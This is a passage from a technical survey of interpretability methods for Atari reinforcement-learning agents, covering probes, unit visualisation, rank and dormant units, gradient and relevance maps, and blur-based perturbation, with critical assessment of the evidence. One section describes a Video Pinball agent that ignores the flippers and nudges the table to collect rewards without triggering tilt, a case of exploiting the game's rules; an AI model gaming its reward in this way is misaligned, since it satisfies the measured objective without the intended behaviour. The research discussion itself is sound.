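When Zhang shifted IRIS's activations along the probe directions, larger shifts changed its predictions more, with a correlation of 0.97 for both the ball and the paddle. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations, which goes a bit beyond the evidence. A large shift in almost any direction would probably disturb the predictions, and Zhang doesn't report a comparison with random directions. A more convincing test would shift the activations towards "ball two columns to the left" and find the ball there in the predicted screen. Shifting the paddle's position changed the predictions about 16 times as much as shifting the ball's, which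 is more informative than the correlations.

### What single units respond to

A probe starts from a variable that the researcher chose in advance. Researchers can also start from a unit and look for whatever activates it. Such and colleagues released the Atari Model Zoo for this purpose, with trained networks for 55 games from seven algorithms. DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X learn Q-values or something close to them, while A2C and IMPALA are actor-critic agents. ES and a genetic algorithm don't use gradients. They change the weights at random and keep or combine the changes that score well. All the networks share the general layout of the 2015 DQN.

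Such and colleagues began with the first layer, whose filters act directly on pixels and can be drawn as small pictures. Some filters in the agents trained with gradients looked like edge detectors, though never as crisp as those in networks trained on photographs. In Venture, where DQN and A2C often fail to learn, their filters looked random, which is some evidence that the structure comes from successful training. The evolutionary agents had less regular filters even when they scored well.

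Unlike the evolutionary agents, gradient-trained agents also gave more weight to the newest of the four frames than to the older ones. Such and colleagues ranked the 55 games by how much weight DQN's filters put on the older frames. Dann and colleagues had earlier used a quite different method to find eight games in which DQN's choices depended on memory, and three of the top four games in the ranking were among them.

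In videos showing every unit's activity beside the game, one filter in the third convolutional layer of an Ape-X agent playing Seaquest had a bright spot that followed the submarine. As a check, many screens were run through the network and sorted by the filter's highest response. The parts of the screens that produced the strongest responses showed submarines. No such specialised unit was found in the two evolutionary agents, whose activity seemed more spread out.

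This is decent evidence that the filter responds to submarines, but each unit in the third layer receives input from an area of 36×36 pixels, about 18% of the picture, so a cut-out also contains other things. The strongest responses also don't show what activates the filter moderately. Such and colleagues don't report how the agent plays without the filter, so we don't know whether the submarine detector affects steering. Successful probes have the same limitation.

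A first-layer filter in a Rainbow agent responded to things that flash on and off. In Seaquest, the oxygen meter flashes when little oxygen is left, and the submarine itself may do the same shortly before the supply runs out. Because a first-layer filter covers only 8×8 pixels, it can detect the flashing at most, not the low oxygen. Another filter always responded most strongly at the same place on the screen, and might give later layers a fixed reference point.

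The value-based agents also played differently from the others. In Seaquest, all three runs of A2C, ES and the genetic algorithm dived to the bottom and shot fish until the oxygen ran out, while the value-based agents played in more sophisticated ways. When Such and colleagues added noise to the screens, agents that learn a policy directly lost a smaller share of their scores than the value-based agents did, although the value-based agents started with higher scores.

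### Screens made to order

Activation maximisation generates an image that strongly activates a unit, rather than searching recorded play for one. It starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation. Such and colleagues applied it to DQN and Rainbow. In Pong, the images for the third convolutional layer of both agents contained vertical lines and small ball-like objects. In Freeway, where the player steers a chicken across a road, the image for one unit of a Rainbow agent contained what look like lanes.

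Rainbow's output layer predicts a probability for each of many possible returns, and an image made for the output representing a low return seemed to show the submarine's location and the seabed. The images for DQN's Q-values were unreadable, perhaps because a single Q-value combines every possible reason for expecting reward, but nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had the same problem with a DQN. The optimised images had very high Q-values but looked nothing like the game. Blurring, shifting, rotating and cropping the image during optimisation, which help with photographs, didn't fix it. The researchers attribute this to features too simple to reconstruct a meaningful screen, and to a search with too few constraints.

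A search for an input that raises a Q-value can succeed by making tiny changes to all 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 numbers in the input. If changing any one of them by 0.01 shifts the Q-value by just 0.0001, changing each in the direction that raises the Q-value adds about 2.8. That is a large increase for a Q-value, and no viewer would notice the change to the input. Training corrects the network's predictions only for screens that occur in play, so the network can give absurd values to the vast number of images that don't.

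To restrict the search to plausible screens, Rupprecht and colleagues trained a second network on 10,000 frames of the agent's play to compress each screen into 100 numbers and rebuild it, with extra emphasis on the pixels the agent was sensitive to. They then optimised the 100 numbers instead of the pixels. For a Double DQN on Seaquest, they generated screens that maximised the agent's value for each action in turn. Whichever action they chose, many of the screens showed very little oxygen left, a situation in which only "up" makes sense. They suspected that the agent had not learned to surface, and recordings confirmed that suffocation was its main cause of death.

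The second network makes these screens realistic, so their realism is not evidence of what the agent represents. The rebuilt screens can also omit details the agent needs to play well. An agent that scored 64 in Q\*bert scored 31 when it saw only rebuilt screens, though in Pong the score stayed at 14. The Seaquest finding is credible mainly because the researchers later watched the agent play.

### A DQN built to be read

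Annasamy and Sycara changed the network to make its hidden layer easier to interpret. Their DQN compares its hidden vector with 20 learned keys per action, each tied to a fixed value. They trained it with four losses. The first is close to the usual DQN loss, and the second makes the spread of weight over the keys agree from one decision to the next. The third trains the network to rebuild the screen from the hidden vector, and the fourth discourages it from using the same few keys for everything.

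The change didn't hurt play much. After 10 million frames the network averaged 6,132 points in Ms. Pac-Man, against 2,251 for a Double DQN with the same amount of practice. Increasing the weight on rebuilding the screen tenfold gave clearer pictures but cut the score to 3,245. A hidden layer that holds more of the screen evidently isn't always better for playing.

Annasamy and Sycara's evidence that the agent memorised comes mostly from altered screens. In Space Invaders, the agent preferred to shoot from the far left, which worked against the triangle of ships it usually left behind. When they turned the triangle upside down, the agent still shot from the left and failed to clear the ships. In Ms. Pac-Man, they overlaid several training screens, keeping the brightest value of each pixel, which gave an impossible screen with the player in several places at once. The network was highly confident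 in four different actions. This fits their view that the keys respond separately to the player being at particular spots, without representing how the objects relate to each other.

The agent that ignored the extra pellet was also very confident at first, so the paper suggests that the pellet may never have registered in the hidden vector. But these are a few hand-made cases, with no count of how often the agent failed. The only systematic measure, which is weaker evidence, is how often the agent's actions matched those chosen by comparing screens with the pictures behind the keys. They should match nearly always if the agent simply looked up memorised screens, but they matched only 20% of the time on the small grey images that a DQN normally receives.

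### How much learning the scores require

High scores are weaker evidence of rich hidden layers if simpler features can also reach them. Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether hand-written features could. They divided the screen into 16 × 14 tiles and recorded which of the 128 colours appear in each, which gives 28,672 yes-or-no features. They added features for pairs of colours at a given offset, such as "yellow three tiles below red", anywhere on the screen. Other features compare the current screen with the one five frames earlier, to capture movement. The full set has about 20.6 million features, and the Q-value is a weighted sum of them.

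With the pairs within one screen added, the average Pong score in Liang and colleagues' comparison was 4.9, while earlier sets of linear features reached −17.4 at best. A last refinement, Blob-PROST, detects whole patches of one colour instead of tiles, and they describe its results as competitive with DQN's. They conclude that the general form of DQN's representation may often matter more than the specific features it learns. Since the same features served for every game, a network doesn't need to discover game-specific features to get competitive scores in many games.

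Breakout is an exception, which matters for the tunnel strategy. Blob-PROST scored 46.7 and DQN scored 401.2. Something in DQN's training made a big difference in this game, but the comparison can't show how much came from better features and how much from the many other differences between the two methods.

### Feature rank and dormant units

A layer with 512 units may use far fewer than 512 independent directions. To measure this, researchers record the layer's activations for many states in a matrix Φ, with a row per state and a column per unit, and compute its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which give the strength of each independent direction. The effective rank is the smallest number of directions that make up nearly all of the total:

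srank<sub>δ</sub>(Φ) = min { k : (σ₁ + … + σ<sub>k</sub>) / (σ₁ + … + σ<sub>d</sub>) ≥ 1 − δ }

where d is the number of units and δ is usually 0.01. If the singular values are 50, 30, 19 and 1, the first three make up 99% of the total, so the effective rank is 3.

*Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that this rank falls as Q-networks train on their own predictions. On Atari, it fell even when the network had four times as much recorded play to learn from, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the fall. The fall was strongly associated with poor performance. A network that loses rank has fewer independent features for giving different screens different values.

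Dormant units are a related symptom. Researchers usually call a unit dormant if its average activation, divided by the average for its whole layer, is below a small threshold. *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a threshold of 0.001, so a unit that averages 0.0004 in a layer averaging 0.8 is dormant, with a ratio of 0.0005. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, credits Sokar and colleagues (2023) with discovering that dormant units accumulate as agents train.

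Norton's own results complicate the idea that a small representation is a damaged one. He trained PPO agents with a 64-unit layer after the convolutional layers, and in some of them he left the convolutional layers at their random starting weights. He counted a unit as active if it averaged more than 0.01, an absolute threshold, so his counts aren't directly comparable with those of dormant units:

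| Game | Active units, random convolutional layers | Active units, trained convolutional layers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pong | 1–11 | 58–64 |
| Breakout | 17–26 | 52–59 |
| Space Invaders | 42 | 61 |

Two of the Pong agents with random convolutional layers averaged more than 18 points, one with only 7 active units and the other with 11. Random layers therefore preserve much of the information a player needs in Pong, and a handful of units can extract it.

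Norton also silenced the active units, and every Pong agent fell to −21, the worst possible score. This reveals little about the trained agents, because all 64 of their units were active and silencing them cut the rest of the network off from the screen. The test is more informative in Freeway, where some agents' scores did not drop. Holding "up" throughout earns about 65% of the best score there, so those agents had apparently learned to play without using the screen.

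He also measured how evenly a layer's variation is spread, using the participation ratio (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances along independent directions. The ratio is 10 if ten directions vary equally and the others don't vary at all. Among three trained Pong agents, the one with a ratio of 29 averaged 14.4 points, while the two with ratios of 11 and 13 averaged more than 20. The more compact representations went with better play, the opposite of the pattern for rank in Q-networks. Three agents are too few to settle anything, and they were trained with PPO, not DQN. A low ratio could mean either that the network has found what matters or that it can no longer tell screens apart, and the score is needed to distinguish the two.

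### Newer tools, few DQNs

Most recent work of this kind has moved away from value networks. Nobody seems to have published a linear-probe study of a DQN-type agent on Atari in 2025 or 2026, or to have applied sparse autoencoders to one. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden vector h as a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, from which it can rebuild h. Researchers hope that each entry of z represents one recognisable thing, even when single units of h represent several.

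*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to an agent that plays a different game. Its training loss adds a term to the usual two:

‖rebuilt h − h‖² + β‖z‖₁ + 0.1 · ‖predicted action scores − actual action scores‖²

The β term keeps most of z at zero. The last term pushes z to keep information that predicts the agent's choices. This helps somewhat to separate information the network uses from information that is only present, though information can predict a choice without causing it. Repeating the experiment on a DQN would need little preparation, because the Atari Model Zoo includes trained DQN and Rainbow networks, and Anand and colleagues have published labels that could show what each entry of z stands for.

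## Which pixels do gradient and relevance maps point to?

Probes and sorted screens show what information a layer holds, while a saliency map is a heatmap that scores each pixel on the screen for its part in one of the network's outputs. Some methods compute the scores by blurring part of the screen and running the network again. Gradient maps and relevance maps instead work backwards through the network from the output, without changing the screen. These two kinds of map often highlight different pixels on the same screen because they measure different things.

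### Sensitivity and shares

A gradient map, also called a Jacobian map, scores each pixel x<sub>p</sub> by how fast the output changes as that pixel gets brighter:

M<sub>p</sub> = |∂Q(s, a) / ∂x<sub>p</sub>|

If the derivative is 0.02, brightening the pixel by 0.1 raises the Q-value by about 0.002. This estimate is accurate only for small changes. Moving a ball turns some pixels fully on and others fully off, so the derivative may predict the effect poorly.

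Layer-wise relevance propagation divides up the output itself. It starts with the Q-value and passes it back layer by layer, so that the pixel scores add up to the prediction:

Σ<sub>p</sub> R<sub>p</sub> = Q(s, a)

Each unit j hands its relevance R<sub>j</sub> to the units i that feed it, in proportion to their contributions z<sub>ij</sub>, which in the simplest version are activation times weight:

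R<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> (z<sub>ij</sub> / Σ<sub>i′</sub> z<sub>i′j</sub>) R<sub>j</sub>

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 4, one hidden unit h = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂) = 6, and an output Q = 0.5h = 3. The gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, so x₁ appears twice as important in the gradient map. The inputs contribute 2 and 4 to the hidden unit, so relevance propagation divides Q into 1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, and x₂ appears twice as important. Both maps are correct, because the gradient measures how sensitive Q is to each input, while relevance measures how much of Q's current value comes from it.

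If x₁ is instead a black pixel, with a value of 0, and x₂ is 6, Q is still 3 and the gradients are the same, but x₁ contributes nothing and gets no relevance. This is awkward for Atari games, where much of the screen is black. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, the main relevance study of DQN, Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore used a different rule for the first layer, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights and ignores the pixel values. In the example, x₁ gets 2.4 and x₂ gets 0.6, so the black pixel has four times the relevance of x₂ even though it contributes nothing to Q.

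In the other layers they counted only positive contributions, so a pixel with low relevance can still have an effect. For example, if one input contributes +6 to a unit and another contributes −4, the unit's activation is 2 and the first input gets all the relevance, although removing the second would triple the activation.

Both kinds of map are also limited because they start from the Q-value of a single action. If the Q-value is 20.0 for "left" and 19.9 for "right", a relevance map for "left" accounts for the whole 20, while the choice depends on the 0.1 difference. Such a map mostly shows why the network expects a lot of reward on this screen, and it could look almost the same for either action. Explaining the choice would require mapping the difference between the two Q-values.

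### Value and advantage in Enduro

The dueling network comes closer to separating the two. It is a Q-network that splits after the convolutional layers into a value stream V and an advantage stream A, and then recombines them:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − (1/m) Σ<sub>a′</sub> A(s, a′)

where m is the number of actions. Averaging both sides over the actions shows that V is the mean Q-value here, and not the largest one as in DQN. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* trained such a network with Double DQN and drew a gradient map for each stream, using |∇<sub>s</sub>V(s)| for the value and |∇<sub>s</sub>A(s, a*)| for the advantage of the best action a*.

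The published maps come from Enduro, a racing game in which the player overtakes other cars. The value map highlighted the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map was almost empty when no car was ahead, but it highlighted the area immediately in front of the player when a car was there.

This division is sensible, since steering matters most just before a collision, while a car on the horizon affects reward several seconds later. But the evidence is two moments from one game. The advantage map can also highlight a pixel that doesn't change any Q-value. If brightening the pixel raises A equally for every action, the average rises by the same amount and the two changes cancel. Mapping A minus its average would avoid this.

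### Score digits and divers

The score also appeared in the gradient maps that Zahavy and colleagues drew for DQN's predicted value in several games. They thought this might explain why agents of the time got stuck at around 450 points in Breakout. The second wall looks identical to the first, so only the score distinguishes them on screen. A network that had learned to associate scores in the 400s with a nearly empty wall could undervalue the full second wall.

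The explanation is plausible, but a gradient on the digits shows only that small changes there would change the prediction. It doesn't show how large the effect is or how it influences the choice of move. Zahavy and colleagues suggested training an agent without the score pixels, but did not report doing so. Copying the digits from one screen to another and measuring the change in Q would take less computation.

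For Seaquest, they showed three screens on which a diver was available to pick up. On one, the map highlighted the diver, which the agent was shooting at. On another it highlighted a diver and an enemy, and on the last it missed the diver. They concluded that the agent hadn't understood the idea of collecting divers and sometimes treated them as enemies.

The map alone can't support the second half of that conclusion, because a bright patch over a diver looks the same whether the network treats the diver as a target, a danger or something to collect. The shooting suggests a mistake. The conclusion also fits the paper's other evidence, including that an available diver didn't raise the predicted value. One could test it by replacing the diver with an enemy in the same position and checking whether the Q-values barely change.

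### Comparing gradient methods

Plain gradient maps tend to be noisy, and researchers have developed several ways to reduce the noise. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, compared six methods on Breakout and Seaquest. Their agents were a dueling Double DQN, a recurrent version of it with an attention mechanism, and A3C with and without memory.

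Two of the methods are the basis for the rest. Guided backpropagation calculates the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each layer on the way back. Grad-CAM works on the maps A<sup>k</sup> that a convolutional layer produces, one for each filter k. It averages the gradient over each map to get a weight α<sub>k</sub>, then combines the maps and keeps the positive part:

L = max(0, Σ<sub>k</sub> α<sub>k</sub>A<sup>k</sup>)

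The plain gradient was too noisy to be much use with any agent. Guided backpropagation gave the steadiest maps from frame to frame. Grad-CAM worked best on the first convolutional layer, but in Seaquest it did not highlight the oxygen bar or the collected divers, and its maps were sometimes inverted.

In Breakout, the value stream of the dueling Double DQN had stronger gradients around the place where the ball would break through the wall, and the advantage stream had slightly stronger ones around the paddle. This matches the division in Enduro. In Seaquest, the value stream responded to the oxygen bar when the oxygen was gone, but this agent had never learned to surface. Low oxygen predicts the end of the game for an agent that always suffocates, so the value can depend on the oxygen level without improving the agent's actions.

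One agent stayed at a fixed depth and shot left or right. Gradients were strong around fish at that depth and nearly absent around the others, which means the network's outputs hardly responded to fish elsewhere. Recordings would show the agent's habit but not this weak response. Rosynski and colleagues expected the agent to cope badly if the fish changed course.

The gradients of A3C's actor were so small that the researchers multiplied them by 250 to make them visible. This may be because an actor outputs probabilities. When a probability is close to 1, even a large change in the scores it is computed from barely changes it, so a very confident actor can have a faint gradient map.

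No visible link was found between the Grad-CAM maps and the agent's actions. A particular fish was expected to stand out when the agent swam towards or away from it, but none did. This is a serious problem for explaining single decisions with such maps.

The methods were more useful for finding programming errors. One of their networks scored 3,000 to 3,500 points in Seaquest, which looked fine, but its value stream had strong, chaotic gradients, which they traced to two mistakes in the code. They also argued that maps could show early whether a network was learning, since one of their methods highlighted the fish and the submarine after 325 games, long before the scores improved. The evidence for this is weaker, because even random convolutional layers pass on shapes from the screen, and an untrained network would have been the obvious comparison.

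### Ball, paddle, tunnel

Lapuschkin and colleagues used relevance maps to track how DQN changed as it learned Breakout. They trained it six times for 200 epochs of 100,000 weight updates each and saved a snapshot after every epoch, which gave 1,200 networks. They then had a fully trained network play 2,000 frames and selected 500 from early in the game and 500 from late in it. Every snapshot received these same frames, so differences between the snapshots' maps had to come from their weights.

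For each screen, they traced back the Q-value of the snapshot's preferred action. They then added up the relevance in three regions:

- the ball, with a margin of two pixels, as long as it was below the wall
- the paddle, with the same margin, as long as it didn't overlap the ball's region
- the tunnel, meaning the cleared parts of the leftmost and rightmost columns of bricks

Large objects collect more relevance just by being large, and better networks predict higher values. The researchers corrected for both:

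r = (relevance on object / total relevance) × (area of frame / area of object)

If the ball's region covers 1% of the frame and gets 10% of the relevance, then r = 10.

Relevance rose first on the ball and a few epochs later on the paddle, both before the networks could play even moderately well. Lapuschkin and colleagues take this to mean that the convolutional layers had adapted to the moving objects before the later layers could use them. The order also makes sense given the reward, because a ball about to hit a brick predicts an immediate point, whereas the paddle matters only for points that come after the next return.

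The tunnel's relevance was the last to grow, starting after about 40 to 50 epochs and levelling off around epoch 80. The researchers report that the networks also began trying to dig tunnels after roughly 40 epochs.

The maps changed in a similar way within a single game. Early on, nearly all the relevance was on the ball, and some appeared briefly on the paddle as the ball came down. After the ball sped up, the agent aimed at the left column and relevance appeared there. Once the tunnel was open, a cloud of relevance stayed above the wall, even while the ball was below it.

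The six runs and fixed screens make this much better evidence than a few selected heatmaps. The relevance maps also help explain the value trace, where the prediction could have risen because of the gap, the height of the ball or the number of bricks left. They suggest that the area of the gap contributes to the prediction.

### How much the tunnel result depends on the method

The tunnel's pixels are black, so the ordinary sharing rule would give them no relevance. They get some because the first layer uses the squared-weight rule, which spreads each filter's relevance over its whole 8×8 window. Eighteen columns of bricks fit across an 84-pixel picture, so a column is less than five pixels wide. A window that covers the tunnel therefore usually also covers part of its surroundings, such as the neighbouring bricks, and some of the tunnel's relevance may come from a filter that responds to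 those bricks.

The prediction also fixes the total relevance. If the network predicts 23 for a screen, relevance propagation has to distribute 23 among the pixels, even when the prediction depends on a general impression of the screen. The cloud above the wall is evidence that active filters there feed into a high prediction, but not that the agent is trying to put the ball there.

Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated the analysis with gradient maps, but none of the six networks had gradients on the tunnel pixels at any stage. Around the ball, the gradients were strongest next to it rather than on it. The researchers interpret these spots as the places where the ball would have to be to change the prediction most.

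They present this as a reason to prefer relevance maps. But that assumes the networks use the tunnel, which is what the maps were supposed to test. A gradient near zero means that slightly brightening the tunnel's pixels would hardly change the Q-value, which is at least some evidence that the networks don't use it. Rosynski and colleagues did find gradients around the breakthrough point, but in a different network and on selected frames. Filling the tunnel with bricks and measuring the drop in the Q-value would have been more informative than either map.

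The same researchers did run that kind of test on an image classifier that was not a neural network. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag in the corner, and the relevance maps for those photographs were brightest on the tag. When the researchers removed the tag from one, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it classified the picture as a horse. These two edits are convincing evidence that the classifier relied on the tag, but the researchers report no equivalent test for the tunnel.

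### Network depth and replay memory

Lapuschkin and colleagues also trained networks with different designs. The 2013 DQN, which has one fewer convolutional layer than the 2015 design, reached the ball and paddle stages about five epochs later. Its relevance on the tunnel then grew in two steps and ended up higher.

Another network had all three convolutional layers but no 512-unit layer, so its Q-values were weighted sums of the convolutional output. Relevance shifted to the ball and paddle very early, but the tunnel never became prominent. The agent returned only about three-quarters of the balls and played below human level.

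The researchers concluded that this network was too limited in its decision-making to learn advanced strategies. A simpler possibility is that the agent rarely saw a tunnel, so its targets contained little evidence that tunnels raise the score. An agent that misses one ball in four makes about three returns per ball, or 15 in a game of five balls, and the wall has 108 bricks. The network also had far fewer weights, with about 12,500 in its output layer compared with 1.6 million in the layer it lacked, so depth wasn't the only difference.

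The size of the replay memory, the store of past steps used for training, also affected the shift to the tunnel. With 50,000 steps, the shift began earlier, was more gradual and ended at a lower level than with the usual million. With five million, it came later and more suddenly, and ended at a higher level.

The paper suggests that a large memory keeps the agent's clumsy early games for longer, which delays learning about the late game, while a small memory holds too few late positions for the agent to learn the strategy well. This is plausible, but the maps measure only relevance, and the paper gives no count of tunnels dug with each memory size.

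### Bricks, replay and recolouring

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) found something similar, with a better check on behaviour, in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. The algorithms were DQN, QR-DQN (a variant that predicts the spread of possible returns), and the actor-critic methods A2C and PPO. All four used the same convolutional design.

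The researchers calculated relevance on 50 fixed screens per game and summed it for each object. In Breakout, early in training and before the agents' scores rose, relevance shifted from the bricks and the score display to the ball and paddle for every algorithm. The bricks' share then rose again to about 60% in DQN and QR-DQN but stayed near 20% in A2C and PPO.

Unlike Lapuschkin and colleagues, they did not divide by the area of each object, so the 60% partly reflects the size of the wall. This doesn't affect comparisons between algorithms on the same screens.

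They then changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in score,

Δr = (r<sub>changed</sub> − r<sub>normal</sub>) / r<sub>normal</sub>

where r is the average over ten games. For DQN and QR-DQN, Δr approached −1, which means that they lost nearly all their points. For A2C and PPO it stayed around 0. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above it had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

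Here the relevance maps correctly identified which agents depended on the bricks' appearance. That is stronger evidence than any heatmap on its own, but it doesn't show what the agents used the bricks for. A network could use them to find the gap, or it could produce bad Q-values when part of the picture has an unfamiliar brightness. The result for the score display is mild evidence against the worry about score digits, but the experiment changed only the digits' colour, not the number they showed.

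The replay memory seems to be one cause of the difference. When Beylier and colleagues increased its size from 100 steps to a million, the share of relevance on the bricks rose from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with smaller memories also coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect on QR-DQN's robustness was weaker, and each setting had only three agents. Together with the tunnel results, this suggests that training on old experience makes the network rely more on the bricks. DQN's relevance maps may therefore be a poor guide to those of actor-critic agents, even in the same game.

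Their DQN scored about 200 points, half of what the other three algorithms reached and about half of DeepMind's published score, so it may not have learned everything the 2015 agent did.

The reliance on bricks also appeared, in differing amounts, with three other methods: plain gradients, gradients averaged over noisy copies of the screen, and blurring. In a version of Pong that the researchers built, those methods put more than 60% of the importance on the background, while relevance propagation put more on the objects. The researchers count this in favour of relevance propagation, but a map that focuses on objects isn't necessarily accurate. Doubling the size of the ball raised its relevance even in untrained networks, so some of what a map shows comes from the picture and the method rather than from training.

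The same Pong game had versions with two balls and different rewards. Which ball had more relevance for A2C agents depended on the rewards, and when the agents could hit only one ball, they usually went for the one with more relevance. Swapping the balls' colours didn't change this. In one version the second ball gave no reward, but it still had some relevance and the agents sometimes went for it.

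### Pinball without flippers

In Video Pinball, Lapuschkin and colleagues found an agent that ignored the flippers, the levers that keep the ball in play. It steered the ball by nudging the table, but not often enough to trigger the tilt penalty. First it guided the ball through a passage at the top right exactly four times, which earned an extra ball. Then it moved the ball to the top left and bounced it through another passage repeatedly.

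At first, the relevance was on the ball, the right-hand passage and the icons at the bottom of the screen that count the passes. After the fourth pass, it left the icons and shifted to the left. The flippers had almost no relevance throughout the game.

The researchers argue that the maps make this much easier to see than the recordings would, because a viewer can't tell from a recording whether an agent that isn't using the flippers is also ignoring them. That is a fair point, but their rule gives no relevance to inputs that lower a unit's activation. Removing the flippers from the screen would settle whether the agent ignores them.

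They call the agent's behaviour highly strategic because it secures an extra ball and then builds up a bonus that the game awards when the ball is lost. The training setup casts doubt on this interpretation. Their code implements DeepMind's system, in which reward clipping makes a large bonus worth the same as a small one. If it also treated a lost ball as the end of the game, an extra ball would have had no value in training. The agent may have learned only that two places on the table give frequent rewards, and to use the icons on the screen to choose between them.

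Whether this is cheating depends on what one wanted from the agent. The paper notes that the agent plays within the software's rules, but that a real pinball machine would tilt after a few strong nudges.

### Phases in a recording

Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped them automatically, with a method they call spectral relevance analysis. It links each map to its nearest neighbours and uses the eigenvalues of the resulting graph to estimate the number of groups. The number of eigenvalues close to zero before a jump indicates how many well-separated groups there are.

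They applied it to one recording of each game, about 95 seconds long. The Breakout maps fell into two or three groups. The largest covered the early phase, when the wall was mostly intact, and another covered the end, when the ball was above the wall. The raw frames split into many more small groups, mostly by time. The Video Pinball maps fell into three groups, which matched aiming for the right-hand passage and the ball's high and low positions on the left.

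Grouping relevance maps gives a tidier picture than the t-SNE maps of hidden states, because relevance filters out parts of the screen that don't contribute to the prediction. But the relevance is mostly on the ball, so this partly groups the maps by the ball's position. A group of maps with the ball above the wall doesn't show that the agent meant to send it there, since a ball that breaks through by accident ends up in the same place.

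### Is it "understanding"?

Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the Breakout agent's behaviour embodies "an appropriate 'understanding' of the game and its strategic targets" (the inner quotation marks are theirs). They soon qualify this by noting that the agent fails to launch a new ball when the paddle is off-centre.

They recorded one such case with no random moves. The agent moved the paddle right to catch a falling ball but missed. The paddle ended up half hidden at the right edge of the screen, and the network kept choosing "right". The paddle couldn't move any further, so the picture never changed and the game stalled. Relevance on the paddle peaked as the agent tried to reach the ball and fell to almost nothing after the miss.

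The authors conclude that the system "still lacks some deep understanding of the game", which they attribute to a lack of training data from screens with so few bricks left. They say people cope better with such rare situations because they know the rules and can plan. This seems right, but it is hard to reconcile with the stronger statement that the agent understood the aim was to keep the ball above the wall. An agent that understood this would probably notice that there was no ball.

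Their best evidence for something like understanding may be a measurement that needs no heatmap. They compared the highest and lowest Q-values on each screen:

Δq = (q<sub>max</sub> − q<sub>min</sub>) / q<sub>max</sub>

After two epochs of training, Δq fluctuated with no clear pattern. After 200 epochs, it was close to zero nearly all the time, with sharp peaks when a falling ball reached the height at which the paddle had to move. The peaks were larger when the ball was moving faster and a wrong move was harder to correct.

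The network had therefore learned when its moves matter in Breakout, but this knowledge covers only the next second or so of play. The tunnel takes much longer to dig, and the evidence that the network had learned about it still depends on relevance over an area of black pixels that the gradient maps left blank.

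## What happens when part of the screen is blurred or removed?

A perturbation method changes part of the screen, runs the network again and scores that part by how much the output changes. Gradient and relevance maps are computed from the unchanged screen, which is one reason they could not show whether the Breakout networks depended on the tunnel. Perturbation needs only the network's inputs and outputs, so it works on any agent. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) introduced the version that most later work on Atari uses or criticises.

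### Blurring one spot at a time

Their method replaces a small area of the current frame I with a blurred copy of itself. For a spot centred on pixel (i, j), the altered frame is

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M(i, j)) + A(I) ⊙ M(i, j)

where A(I) is the whole frame after a Gaussian blur with a width of 3 pixels, and ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The mask M(i, j) is a bell-shaped spot with a variance of 25, or a width of 5 pixels. If the mask is 1 at its centre, the altered frame there comes entirely from the blurred copy. At 5 pixels from the centre the blurred copy contributes 61%, and at 10 pixels 14%.

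The blur almost erases small objects. A bright ball two pixels wide and two high keeps about 7% of its brightness, because the blur spreads the rest over the surroundings. The blur changes nothing in the middle of a large uniform area, so blurring there can never produce a high score. But it partly fills a narrow tunnel by mixing in brightness from the bricks beside it.

The score for each spot is half the squared change in the output:

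S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here I′ is the altered frame and π is the list of logits, the numbers from which the actor calculates its action probabilities. A second map uses the critic's value V in the same way. Greydanus and colleagues blurred a spot at every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80×80 frame, which takes 256 extra runs of the network per frame.

This score can be higher where the gradient is lower. Suppose Q = 2·min(x, 0.5), where x is the brightness of an input, so Q stops rising once x reaches 0.5. At x = 1, the gradient is 0, but removing the input (setting x to 0) lowers Q from 1 to 0, which gives a score of ½ · 1² = 0.5. At x = 0.2, the gradient is 2, but removing the input lowers Q by only 0.4, which gives a score of 0.08.

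The result also depends on how much of the input the blur removes. If the blur lowers x only from 1 to 0.6, Q stays at 1 and the score is 0.

Squaring discards the sign of the change and exaggerates differences, since a change three times as large gets nine times the score. Using logits can also mislead. If a blur raises all six logits in Pong by 1, the action probabilities stay the same, but the score is ½ · 6 · 1² = 3.

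### Kill shots, targets and tunnels

The agents in this study were A3C agents, not DQNs. They received one frame at a time and used a recurrent layer of 256 units to carry information from one frame to the next. Greydanus and colleagues trained them for 40 million frames on Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout, then watched saliency videos of three episodes of 2,000 frames.

The Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. While the ball approached and the agent lined up this shot, the map highlighted almost nothing except the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. After the shot, it highlighted almost only the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise sequence of moves that exploits a predictable opponent.

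The faint ball is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The method blurs only the current frame, so the recurrent layer still holds whatever it recorded about the ball from earlier frames. Another part of the screen may supply the same information. If Q = max(x₁, x₂) and both inputs are 1, removing either one changes nothing, so both score 0 even though Q depends entirely on them. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so it could act as the second input.

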